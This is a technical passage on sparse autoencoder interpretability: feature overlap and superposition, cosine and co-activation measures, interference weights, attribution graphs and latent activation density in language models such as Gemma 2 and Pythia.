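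A set of directions reaches the bound only if its total overlap is minimal and every pair has the same absolute cosine. The pentagon has the smallest possible total, but its largest overlap is 0.81, above the bound of 0.61. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that at most m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions can have the same absolute cosine for every pair, which allows three directions in a plane and about 2.7 million in 2,304 dimensions.

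In the large example, the Welch bound is 0.0205 and the typical random cosine is 0.0208. The mean squared cosine of random directions is 3.6% above the minimum. A typical cosine of 0.02 in a dictionary is therefore not evidence that training spread the directions out carefully.

A mean squared cosine at its minimum is also not evidence of superposition, because the average only measures how evenly the columns cover the layer's dimensions. Suppose a layer has 2,304 perpendicular feature directions and no superposition, and an SAE learns each direction 28 times, for a total of 64,512 latents. The mean squared cosine is then exactly the minimum. The histogram would show the duplicates as a spike at 1 and all other pairs as a spike at 0.

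The Welch bound also applies to any list of more than m directions, regardless of the model. If a researcher chooses a dictionary of n = 65,536 directions for a layer of width 2,304, some of them must overlap, however the dictionary is trained.

### The cost of all pairs

The full matrix for 65,536 latents has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 GB at four bytes each, compared with 0.6 GB for the decoder matrix. For a dictionary with a million latents, it would take more than 4 TB. Computing the matrix is less of an obstacle than storing it, because a modern graphics processor can finish the roughly 10 trillion multiplications for 65,536 latents in seconds.

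Software can compute the matrix of cosines in blocks and discard each block after use. With blocks of 8,192 latents, a dictionary of 65,536 latents splits into eight parts, and each pair of parts gives a table of 67 million cosines, or 268 MB. The program adds these values to the histogram and updates the running totals and the list of largest cosines. Because the matrix is symmetric, 36 such tables cover every pair, and the result is exact.

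The mean squared cosine can be computed exactly without forming VᵀV, because the squared entries of VᵀV have the same sum as those of VVᵀ, which is only m × m. For Gemma 2 2B, VVᵀ takes 21 MB however many latents the dictionary has. Subtracting n from the sum removes the diagonal of VᵀV, and dividing by n(n − 1) then gives the mean.

A nearest-neighbour search keeps only the few highest cosines for each latent. For very large dictionaries, approximate versions sort the directions into groups and compare each latent only with members of nearby groups. This avoids most of the comparisons but can miss some close pairs. A search for the highest cosines also misses opposite directions, which require a second search with the sign of each query reversed.

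Sampling is the simplest remedy, but it works much better for typical pairs than for rare ones. A random sample of 1,024 latents contains about 524,000 pairs, enough to estimate the middle of the histogram, but it has only about a 1 in 4,100 chance of including both members of a particular pair. If the dictionary had 1,000 pairs of duplicates, the sample would probably contain no complete pair. Comparing the 1,024 sampled latents with all 65,536 takes 67 million cosines, which fit in a single manageable table, and in that case would reveal the duplicates of about 31 latents.

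### Overlap among output tokens

Liu and colleagues measured directions that are part of the model itself, which avoided the uncertainty of a learned dictionary. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as that feature's direction. They studied four families of open models: OPT from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion, Pythia from 70 million to 12 billion, and four sizes of GPT-2. For each model, they scaled the rows to length 1 and computed every pairwise cosine in batches of 8,192.

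The mean squared cosine roughly followed 1/m across the models, though the points were scattered and the researchers didn't fit a line to them. No row had a length near zero, so every token had a direction, even though the vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens and the layers at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in what they call strong superposition, where every feature has a direction and the directions overlap.

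The measurement is good evidence that the token directions spread over most of the available dimensions. It doesn't show that training arranged them in any particular way, because random directions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/m. The variation around the mean is more informative. In toy models with 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues found that the most strongly represented features had a mean squared overlap close to the minimum. When the features were about equally frequent, their overlaps also varied much less in size than those of random directions, which suggests that training had moved them towards an arrangement with equal overlaps. When frequencies differed, rarer features had larger overlaps.

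Liu and colleagues use the 1/m rule to explain why larger language models make better predictions. If interference causes much of the error, the part of the loss that depends on model size should also fall as 1/m. They fitted losses on four text collections, with a separate constant for each combination of collection and model family, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. But wider models are usually deeper as well, and they acknowledge that their explanation needs the error from the layers' processing to shrink at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues add that one can't tell from overlaps in the output matrix what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

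### Training for almost perpendicular features

An SAE's dictionary can have more overlap than it needs. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether reducing this overlap makes it easier to change one concept without disturbing others. They started with a TopK SAE that had 65,536 latents and placed it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so the sizes match the worked example above. With 20 latents active per token, they trained it further on mathematical problems and added a penalty to the loss:

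λ Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩², summed over all pairs of latents

Calculating this sum for every pair at each training step would take too much compute, so the researchers used 1,024 randomly drawn latents each time. They then froze the decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it, with all of the layer's information passing through the SAE. The two stages took about 24 hours on four processors with 80 GB of memory each. They compared three positive values of λ with a version trained without the penalty.

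Overlap was highest without the penalty and fell steadily as λ increased. With columns of length 1, random directions would give an average sum of 227 for 1,024 latents drawn from this dictionary, and no arrangement of the full dictionary could bring that average below 219. The penalty uses inner products, which equal cosines only at length 1, so any further reduction would have to come from shorter columns.

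For the intervention test, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents that each represented a male first name. They ran the model on 30 word problems about men or boys and, whenever the latent for the original name was active, turned it off and added the direction for another name. Testing every ordered pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 trials. The new name appeared in the answer in 74.9% of trials with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it. Mathematical accuracy did not differ significantly.

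Other results were less consistent. The researchers measured what share of the original answer remained, in the same order, after the swap. It was 76.3% without the penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. The change in which latents were active followed the same pattern. If lower overlap were the only cause of cleaner edits, the weaker penalties should have helped a little too.

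The experiment changed the language model as well as the dictionary. It provides some evidence that one can build a model with more separable features with little loss of performance on this task, but it can't show how much the features of the original Gemma 2 2B overlapped.

### How many features one linear readout can serve

Small cosines limit interference, but the number of active features also matters. Suppose k features are active with values between −1 and 1, and no two of their unit-length directions have an absolute cosine above μ. Reading one feature by projecting onto its direction then gives an error of at most kμ. For k = 20 and the random dictionary's maximum of 0.14, this bound is 2.8, which is larger than any feature value. If the active features have random directions and values of 1 or −1, positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the typical error is √20/48, or about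 0.09.

Garg and colleagues study the worst case. They ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover all d features with an error below ε, whichever k of them are active. Their construction chooses random directions with no absolute cosine above ε/k, which keeps the total error below ε. Up to a small correction, the proof requires a width of

m = 4k² ln(d)/ε²

Squaring the number of features only doubles the width given by the formula, so the number of features can grow exponentially with width. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the width. For 65,536 features, with 20 active at a time and an error below 0.5, the formula gives about 71,000 dimensions, more than one per feature. At a width of 2,304, the same guarantee covers only three active features.

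A count of nearly perpendicular directions overstates how many a layer can use. About 10 billion random directions fit into 2,304 dimensions with every absolute cosine below 0.2. But reading them with an error below 0.5 is guaranteed only if at most two are active at once, since three overlaps just under 0.2 can add up to nearly 0.6.

No arrangement of the directions avoids the near-quadratic growth in k. Let bᵢ be the direction used to read feature i, which may differ from its feature direction wᵢ. Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of all inner products ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩. Its diagonal entries must be near 1 for the readings to be correct, and its rank is at most m. A large matrix with such a diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. Therefore, if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

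A theorem about graphs then shows that some reading direction in these pairs must have at least 2k interfering partners. At least k of them shift its reading the same way, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are active together. The required width therefore grows at least as (k²/log k) · log(d/k).

For features that are either 0 or 1, applying a threshold or a ReLU after the linear readout doesn't remove this limit. This is consistent with the earlier example, where a ReLU corrected the reading of two features in one dimension when only one was active. Garg and colleagues' result is about how the required width grows with the number of active features. It also requires the readout to succeed on every combination, so a layer that only has to be right on most real text may need much less width.

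Separate reading directions removed the interference in the earlier example of two features with an inner product of 0.6. They can do the same for a larger set of features with higher cosines. For example, if c₁, c₂, …, a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, each feature can have the direction cᵢ + 3a and the reading direction cᵢ + 3b. Every pair of feature directions then has a cosine of 0.9, but the reading directions are perpendicular to the shared component 3a, so ⟨cᵢ + 3b, cⱼ + 3a⟩ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise.

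Garg and colleagues prove that a version of this construction also works with more features than dimensions. It needs longer vectors. If all vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, different features' directions must be nearly perpendicular. A histogram of decoder cosines is therefore incomplete without the encoder. The table EV holds every inner product ⟨eᵢ, vⱼ⟩ and shows how strongly each latent's pre-activation responds to each decoder direction, including those of other latents.

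### What a high cosine can mean

Suppose two decoder columns have a cosine similarity of 0.7, far higher than would occur by chance. They may belong to unrelated features whose directions are close because the layer has too few dimensions to keep them apart, in which case the overlap can cause interference.

The features may also be related, like "Christmas" and "December" in the word-list models of Prieto and colleagues, where the overlap helps the reconstruction. A vector shared by all the decoder columns can have a similar effect on the histogram because it shifts every cosine upwards, so it helps to subtract the average column and plot the cosines again.

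Sometimes the overlap comes from the SAE rather than the model. When absorption builds "begins with s" into the latent for "snake", that latent's decoder column may become an equal mixture of the directions for the two properties. Its cosine with the general "begins with s" latent is then 0.71, even if the model's own directions are perpendicular. An SAE can also learn one feature many times, as with the 593 latents near a single high-variance direction, or cover a curved feature with a row of similar latents.

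Near-duplicates make the latent values ambiguous as well. Miller and colleagues restate a classical result that a description of an activation with at most K latents is the only one that sparse if

K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest absolute cosine in the dictionary. A random dictionary with a maximum of 0.14 satisfies this for up to four active latents. If a single pair has a cosine of 0.9, the guarantee covers only one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so larger combinations may still have a unique description. But when two columns are almost parallel, the SAE can shift activity from one to the other with little effect on the reconstruction.

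Cosine similarity alone can't distinguish duplicate latents from latents for two related features. The weaker examples on the feature pages can help, as can data on how often the two latents are active together. The distinction affects the feature count, since duplicates should count as one feature and related features as two. An orthogonality penalty penalizes high cosines in both cases alike, so it may separate "Christmas" from "December" as readily as it removes a duplicate.

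## When overlap affects what the model computes

If all feature directions have length 1, an active feature shifts the reading of another by its value times the cosine between them. An inactive feature has no effect, however large the cosine. The error therefore depends on which features are active together, which a table of cosines doesn't show.

Suppose features A and B have a cosine of 0.3, and each is active on 1% of tokens with a value of 1. When only B is active, the reading of A is 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5, like those in a JumpReLU SAE, sets it to zero. When both are active, the reading of A is 1.3, which is above the threshold, so the error of 0.3 remains. Errors therefore remain only on tokens where both features are active, which are at most 1% of tokens.

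| How often B accompanies A | Tokens with both, per million | Share of A's active tokens with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% |
| As often as chance would give | 100 | 1% |
| 80% of the time | 8,000 | 80% |

The cosine is the same in all three rows, so a heatmap of overlaps would show three identical cells.

The third case has the most errors, but they are easy to predict. When A is active, the interference averages 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Subtracting this constant leaves an error of 0.06 on tokens with both features and −0.24 on tokens with A alone, which cuts the mean squared error on A's tokens from 0.072 to 0.014. If B always accompanied A, subtracting a constant would remove the error.

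### Plotting which features occur together

To plot co-activation, the software builds a table X with a row for each token and a column for each latent. An entry is 1 if the latent is active on that token and 0 otherwise. The product XᵀX then gives the number of tokens on which each pair of latents is active together. This takes relatively little computation because a token with 40 active latents adds to only 780 pairs.

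Frequent latents dominate the raw counts. One remedy is to divide each pair's count by the count expected by chance, which gives 0, 1 and 80 for the three cases in the table. Another is to divide each row by that latent's count, which gives the fraction of its activations on which each other latent also fires. The resulting matrix isn't symmetric. For example, a latent for animals might fire on nearly every token that activates a latent for snakes, while the snake latent fires on few of the tokens that activate the animal latent.

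A heatmap of the result is readable only if related latents are next to each other. Prieto and colleagues use calendar order to plot the correlations between the names of the twelve months in Wikipedia text. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, so the cells with strong correlations form a band along the diagonal that continues in the corners.

For larger sets, the software can draw a graph with a node for each latent and a link between any two latents whose score exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff affects this graph as strongly as the radius affects a ball mapper graph.

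Both plots need a lot of text. Two latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire on the same token by chance about once in 100 million tokens, so finding no overlap in a sample of 5 million is almost no evidence that they exclude each other.

For interference within one activation vector, the relevant count is how often latents fire on the same token. A latent that responds only to "December" and one that responds only to "Christmas" may never do so, even if the two words often appear in the same paragraph.

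### Correlated features that help each other

Features that often occur together can share information, so overlap between their directions can be useful. In the earlier example, suppose B always accompanies A, and the model shortens A's direction to a squared length of 0.7. If the inner product with B is still 0.3, the reading of A is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, because the interference from B makes up for the shorter direction.

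Prieto and colleagues show that a linear autoencoder works this way whenever the feature values vary in at most m dimensions. The total squared length of its directions is then m, whereas giving every feature a direction of length 1 would require a total of d. This explains why a narrow layer or a penalty on large weights encourages such arrangements.

They tested the idea on their word-list autoencoder. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the R² for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames was above 0.5. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation examples that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false reading of "Beatles".

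Many features still depended on this kind of filtering. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words at the chosen threshold (an R² of 0.5), but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

Shared information is especially useful to the autoencoder because it only has to reproduce its input, which it can do by inferring "Beatles" from the names around it. In a language model, the correct prediction sometimes depends on whether the word was actually there, so the same overlap could cause errors in later layers.

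Co-activation data can also help explain a shape in a plot. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the relative position of pairs of American cities, with each pair appearing only once so that no cities were correlated. The embeddings still contained a map of the cities, because the task requires coordinates. So if the parts of a ring or map don't occur together in the data, the shape may come from a quantity the network computes with, even if the layer has no superposition.

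### Weighting overlap by co-activation

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine overlap and co-activation in one measure, which they call effective interference:

Iᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ × average of zᵢzⱼ over all tokens

The average equals the share of tokens on which both latents are active times the average product of their values on those tokens. For the three cases in the table, Iᵢⱼ is 0, 0.00003 and 0.0024.

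This number measures how much a pair adds to the squared length of the SAE's reconstruction. Two latents with value 1 and perpendicular columns give a squared length of 2. If the cosine between their columns is 0.3, the squared length is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive contribution constructive and a negative one destructive, but neither term means the reconstruction is better or worse.

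Four types of SAE were trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token. In the most restricted type, every encoder row equalled its decoder column and there were no offsets. The other types allowed offsets, encoder rows of varying length, or encoder rows completely separate from the decoder columns.

During training, the total squared overlap in the dictionary rose, while the total squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training was separating the pairs that occurred together, even though a histogram of cosines would have made the dictionary look increasingly crowded. In the restricted version, the pairs that co-activated most strongly ended up with cosines near zero.

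The less restricted versions allowed many of these pairs to keep positive cosines. Some SAEs compensated with offsets, and the learned values closely matched the prediction

bᵢ = −Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ × (average of zⱼ when latent i is active), summed over all j other than i

In the example with features A and B, this is the constant −0.24. SAEs with separate encoder rows used those rows instead. For strongly co-active pairs, ⟨eᵢ, vⱼ⟩ stayed near zero even where the decoder columns overlapped. In these SAEs, the constructive and destructive terms together amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length, and their net effect was about 15–25% of it.

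Costa and Tolooshams plot the density of the pairs, with cosine on one axis and the average of zᵢzⱼ on the other. Pairs with a large cosine and an average near zero overlap without interacting. But if an SAE splits one feature into two latents, their effective interference can change even though the model hasn't.

### Virtual weights between layers

Overlap also affects the connections between features in different layers. The virtual weight from latent i to latent j in a later layer is

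⟨vᵢ, eⱼ⟩

which is the factor that multiplies zᵢ in the formula for transcoder contributions. A large positive value means that latent i, when active, pushes latent j towards firing through the residual stream.

Software can list every virtual weight without running the model on any text, but the list isn't a reliable wiring diagram of the model because there are far too many virtual weights for training to have set each one separately. Two transcoders with 16,384 latents each in Gemma 2 2B have 268 million virtual weights between them, all determined by 75 million encoder and decoder entries. Changing a direction to create one useful connection also changes its inner products with thousands of other directions.

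In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Anthropic, July 2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly call the useless by-products interference weights. They reinterpret the toy autoencoder as a circuit that copies each feature to its own output. Ideally, each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature. In the pentagon, the actual weights are the entries of the Gram matrix, so each feature has four interference weights, two of them nearly as large as its weight to itself.

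There are several ways to define an interference weight in a trained model. One is to take the difference between the observed weight and the weight the model would have with enough dimensions. Another is to remove the weight and count it as interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

A scatter plot can help distinguish real weights from interference weights when a model has been trained twice from different random starting values. Olah and colleagues trained two toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions and plotted each virtual weight in one against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

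In a toy model that had to compute a more complicated function of 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe all of this work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### Interference weights in a small language model

A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), looks for these weights in a transformer trained on real text. Anthropic's researchers fitted a transcoder with 4,096 latents to the MLP of a one-layer model with a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters. This gave about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

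The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "E" has to follow "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The example is unusually convincing because it involves only input and output tokens, whose directions are part of the model, so transcoder errors can't explain it.

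The researchers scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight that adds amounts a to the scores of the possible next tokens, it is

½ × average over tokens of the variance of a

where the variance uses the model's own probabilities for those next tokens. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. It measures what one actually wants to know, but takes much more computation.

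The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves it far down the list and puts the correct "E" in second place. Sorting by size works better for a latent that responds to Chinese text, where the largest virtual weights already lead to sensible tokens and re-sorting by effectiveness changes little.

Many virtual weights were unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 48% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, though many of these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even after filtering, tens of millions of weights would remain to interpret in a one-layer model. The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder latents are the wrong units for a compact description.

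Neither score is practical to compute for every weight in a frontier model. Multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two latents are active together takes less compute. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many virtual weights whose two latents never fired together in millions of tokens. A heatmap of virtual weights would include these, so it is best read alongside a co-activation matrix.

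### What weights can show about one latent

Virtual weights can still be useful for studying individual latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) shows this for published SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and Deng compare each latent's encoder row with the embeddings of all input tokens, which suggests what makes the latent fire. They also multiply its decoder column by the unembedding matrix, as a feature page does, and by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads.

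Liu and Deng's test counts a latent as meaningful if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of latents in each Gemma model pass the output-token version of this test. That figure depends on the cutoffs, which they set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers was stable when they varied the cutoffs. In Llama, latents in early layers mostly match input tokens, and those in late layers mostly match output tokens. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, and its pass rate is high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle.

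They checked the output tokens by removing latents from a running model. Removing a latent that had passed changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparison latent that was active on the same token and had a decoder column of matching length changed that score by 0.02 to 0.13. Each test used the prompt that activated the latent most strongly, so the result may not hold for weak activations.

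Liu and Deng look for latents that attract attention by calculating scores between all pairs of latents and applying the softmax as if the whole dictionary were present in one text. A real text activates only a few latents at each position, so many high-scoring pairs may never occur in the same text. Removing the selected latents did affect attention far more than removing comparison latents, which shows that the method finds some real connections, but not that a typical high score in the table reflects one.

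### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at its next token for one prompt. It leaves out every latent that is inactive on that prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that computes and displays these graphs, using a method that Anthropic researchers had published earlier that year.

The software first builds a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. It runs the original model on the prompt and holds the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from that run. With these fixed, each latent's pre-activation is a linear function of the nodes before it.

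The graph has four kinds of node:

- the embedding of each input token
- each active latent, at each token position
- the most likely next tokens, by default up to ten or enough to cover 95% of the probability
- an error node for each MLP and position, which holds the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder didn't reproduce

An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. Between two latents at the same position, its main part is the source's value zᵢ times the virtual weight ⟨vᵢ, eⱼ⟩. The fixed attention patterns add similar terms for information that moves between positions. One backward pass through the model computes all the edges into a chosen node.

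Suppose a latent with a threshold of 1 receives 1.0 from an earlier latent, 0.3 from a token embedding and 0.3 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 1.6, so it fires. If a user removes the earlier latent, the pre-activation falls to 0.6 and the latent turns off. Its value drops by 1.6, although the edge between the two latents had a weight of only 1.0. Edge weights therefore accurately measure contributions to the pre-activation, but they poorly predict the effects of interventions.

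The full graph is too dense to read, so the software prunes it. Users choose how much of the total influence on the output to keep, such as 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. The display shows the remaining graph, the strongest inputs and outputs of a selected node, and that node's feature page. Users can pin important nodes to a smaller diagram and merge those that seem to have the same role into a supernode.

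The diagram is a hypothesis, which the user can test by setting a latent to a new value and running the model again. Hanna and colleagues use the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" as an example. One command sets a latent in layer 8 to 5 and returns the new next-token scores. If a supernode seems to represent basketball, suppressing it should make "basketball" less likely. By late 2025, the library had handled models with up to 14 billion parameters.

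Limiting the graph to one prompt removes most interference weights. Suppose two layers have 16,384 latents each, and 80 are active in each layer. Only 6,400 of the 268 million virtual weights between the layers can then produce an edge at a given position. The "utions" weight would appear only if "utions" were among the most likely next tokens, and in the ACETYLCHOLINE example other paths had lowered that token's score. Olah and colleagues say Anthropic turned to these graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. Some interference can remain between latents that are active together.

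The graph also leaves out parts of the computation. A latent that stays inactive because other nodes suppress it has no node. For example, the one-layer model has a latent that fires on line breaks in code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from firing on those tokens. A graph for a prompt that ends in a space would not show this suppression. A graph also doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one token rather than another, because the attention patterns are fixed. When much of the influence comes from error nodes, the graph may be missing the part of the computation that matters.

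A single graph is also weak evidence about other prompts. Two latents that are never active together in ordinary text could both be active on an unusual or deliberately constructed prompt, where their virtual weight would matter. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights when studying whether a model's goals are safe, but they aren't fully convinced.

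### Do models correct interference?

If a model computes with many overlapping features, small errors could accumulate from layer to layer. Theoretical work predicts that such a model must suppress interference while preserving real features, so its later layers should be more sensitive to changes along feature directions than along other directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) introduces a test of this prediction.

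In one experiment, researchers took layer 2 activations from 30 short pieces of web text, gradually rotated each one towards a chosen direction while keeping its length the same, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had little effect, like small movements around the days of the week in Llama. Beyond a certain angle, the effect became large.

The test compares this angle for two candidate feature directions and for mixtures of them. If x and y are the amounts of each direction needed to reach the large effect, divided by the amount needed when that direction is used alone, the results fit the curve

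xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the curve is a circle, and an even mixture works as well as either direction alone. With a larger p, the mixture has to go further to have the same effect. A response with p = 2 can be sensitive to at most m independent directions, where m is the number of dimensions in the layer, so it can't favour more than m feature directions, but this limit doesn't apply when p is above 2.

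The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. The contrastive directions are differences of means between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers.

| Type of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE decoder columns | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
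| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

Differences between random prompts are the strictest control because they are built the same way as the contrastive directions and have the same general statistics, but share no concept. The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and for other layers and ways of measuring the response. When the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2. The same happened in a small artificial network whose true features they knew, which suggests that imperfect estimates of the feature directions lower the measured value.

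The effect is modest. At p = 2.42, an even mixture has to go about 6% further than at p = 2, compared with 41% further if each direction had its own independent threshold.

The strength of the evidence also varies by type of direction. The SAE result comes from the 33 most active latents in one layer of one model. The confidence interval for the MELBO result barely excludes 2, and MELBO selects directions for their strong effect, which may by itself make them more effective than their mixtures. The contrastive directions don't have this selection problem, so they provide the best support for the prediction.

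Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that explanations other than error correction are possible. Training may have made the model robust to small changes for other reasons, or ordinary activations may lie on a curved surface, with later layers moving any that leave it back onto it. The experiment also adds artificial disturbances, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model removes interference caused by its own active features.

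A high p isn't enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions that maximize p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

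## Measuring how often features are active

Two overlapping directions interfere only on tokens where both features are active, so the effect of superposition depends on how often features occur. A latent's activation density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires, estimates how often its feature occurs. The densities of all n latents sum to L0, the average number of latents active per token, so the average density is L0/n. A dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80 has an average density of 0.12%. Two latents that fire independently at that density fire together on about 1.5 tokens in a million. If each fired on 10% of tokens, they would fire together on one token in 100.

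### The density histogram

To plot the densities, the software runs T tokens of text through the model and the SAE, counts the number of tokens cᵢ on which latent i fires, and calculates

log₁₀(cᵢ/T)

The histogram shows how many latents fall into each interval of log₁₀ density. The scale is logarithmic because densities can range from above 10% to below one in a million, and on a linear scale nearly every latent would fall in the first bar. A latent that never fired has a density of zero, which has no logarithm. Some software leaves such latents out, and some adds a tiny constant such as 10⁻¹⁰ to every density, which puts them in a separate spike at −10.

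The table describes an invented dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80, simplified so that all latents in a region have the same density.

| Region | Density | Latents | Average number active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 30% | 66 | 19.8 |
| Middle | 0.2% | 30,000 | 60 |
| Rare | 0.001% | 20,000 | 0.2 |
| Dead | 0 | 15,470 | 0 |

The 66 dense latents are 0.1% of the dictionary and would barely show in the histogram, but they account for a quarter of all activations. A second histogram that weights each latent by its density makes them visible.

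A dense latent may represent a common property, such as being near the start of a text. It may also be an artifact of the SAE, which can reduce its error by keeping a few latents on most of the time to cover directions with high variance. Both cases look the same in the histogram, so dense latents are worth checking individually. Rare latents are also ambiguous, since some represent unusual subjects and others may have overfitted to a handful of training passages.

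Dead latents can also distort the other plots, so they are best removed first. A latent that died early in training may still have a decoder column close to its random starting direction. In the invented dictionary, 42% of all pairs include at least one dead latent, so a histogram of cosines over all pairs would look more like the random baseline than one restricted to live latents.

### Rare latents that look dead

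The left side of the histogram depends heavily on the size of the text sample. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent with a true density of one in a million should fire about 10 times. If the activations are independent, the count varies by about √10, or 3.2, so the estimated density has an error of roughly a third. A latent with a density of one in 100 million should fire 0.1 times on average, so there is a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) that it never fires and looks dead even though nothing is wrong with it.

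Sampling can create patterns in a density histogram that don't exist in the dictionary. If 100,000 latents all have a density of one in 10 million, then in a sample of 10 million tokens, about 37,000 of them will never fire, 37,000 will fire once, 18,000 will fire twice and 8,000 will fire three times or more. The histogram would show a large group of seemingly dead latents and a row of separate spikes, whereas a perfect measurement would put every latent in one bar.

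Real activations are not fully independent, because a latent for a rare subject tends to fire several times in one document. If a latent with 10 expected activations fires in bursts of five, the sample contains about two bursts. The relative error in its estimated frequency then grows from a third to about 70%, and the chance of seeing no activations rises from almost zero to 14%. For rare latents, the number of documents therefore matters more than the number of tokens.

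If a latent never fires in a sample of independent tokens, one can be 95% confident that its density is below three divided by the sample size. For 10 million tokens, that limit is three in 10 million. A 95% chance of seeing a latent with a density of one in 100 million fire at least once requires 300 million tokens, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Pre-activations can provide some evidence with less compute. A latent whose pre-activation sometimes comes close to its threshold is more likely to be rare, and one whose pre-activation always stays far below it is more likely to be dead.

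### Dead latents in large dictionaries

Dead latents became a well-known problem with the large dictionaries of 2024. Shi and colleagues estimate that roughly 65% of the latents in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, compared with 7% in OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4. OpenAI's dictionary was trained with a separate task for dead latents.

That task is still in use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe it for their BatchTopK SAEs, which treat a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for a set number of training steps. On each token, the software takes the error that the live latents left, e = h − ĥ, and uses the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to build an estimate ê of it. Training then also reduces

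‖e − ê‖²

so a dead latent can move towards something that the dictionary is missing. JumpReLU SAEs need a different remedy because each latent has its own threshold θᵢ. The researchers follow an Anthropic recipe from 2025 that adds a small penalty for each dead latent, proportional to the distance between its pre-activation and θᵢ. This pushes the pre-activation up and the threshold down until the latent fires again.

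The share of dead features is hard to compare between dictionaries because it depends on the test text as well as on training, as Paulo and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 9B showed.

### Sparse neurons

Researchers also describe the neurons of language models as sparse. Neurons are units in the model's own MLPs, whereas latents belong to a network trained afterwards. A neuron that responds to 50 unrelated features, each active on 0.1% of tokens, is active on nearly 5% of tokens. A polysemantic neuron can therefore have a much higher density than any feature it responds to.

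In some models, one can count how many neuron activations are exactly zero. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *BitSparse* for Nemotron-H-8B, whose MLPs apply a ReLU and then square the result. On average, 92.73% of the activations were zero, and the share was at least 91.76% in each of 256 batches of text. Training can produce this sparsity without an objective that explicitly rewards it. In a 162-million-parameter model that they trained themselves, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

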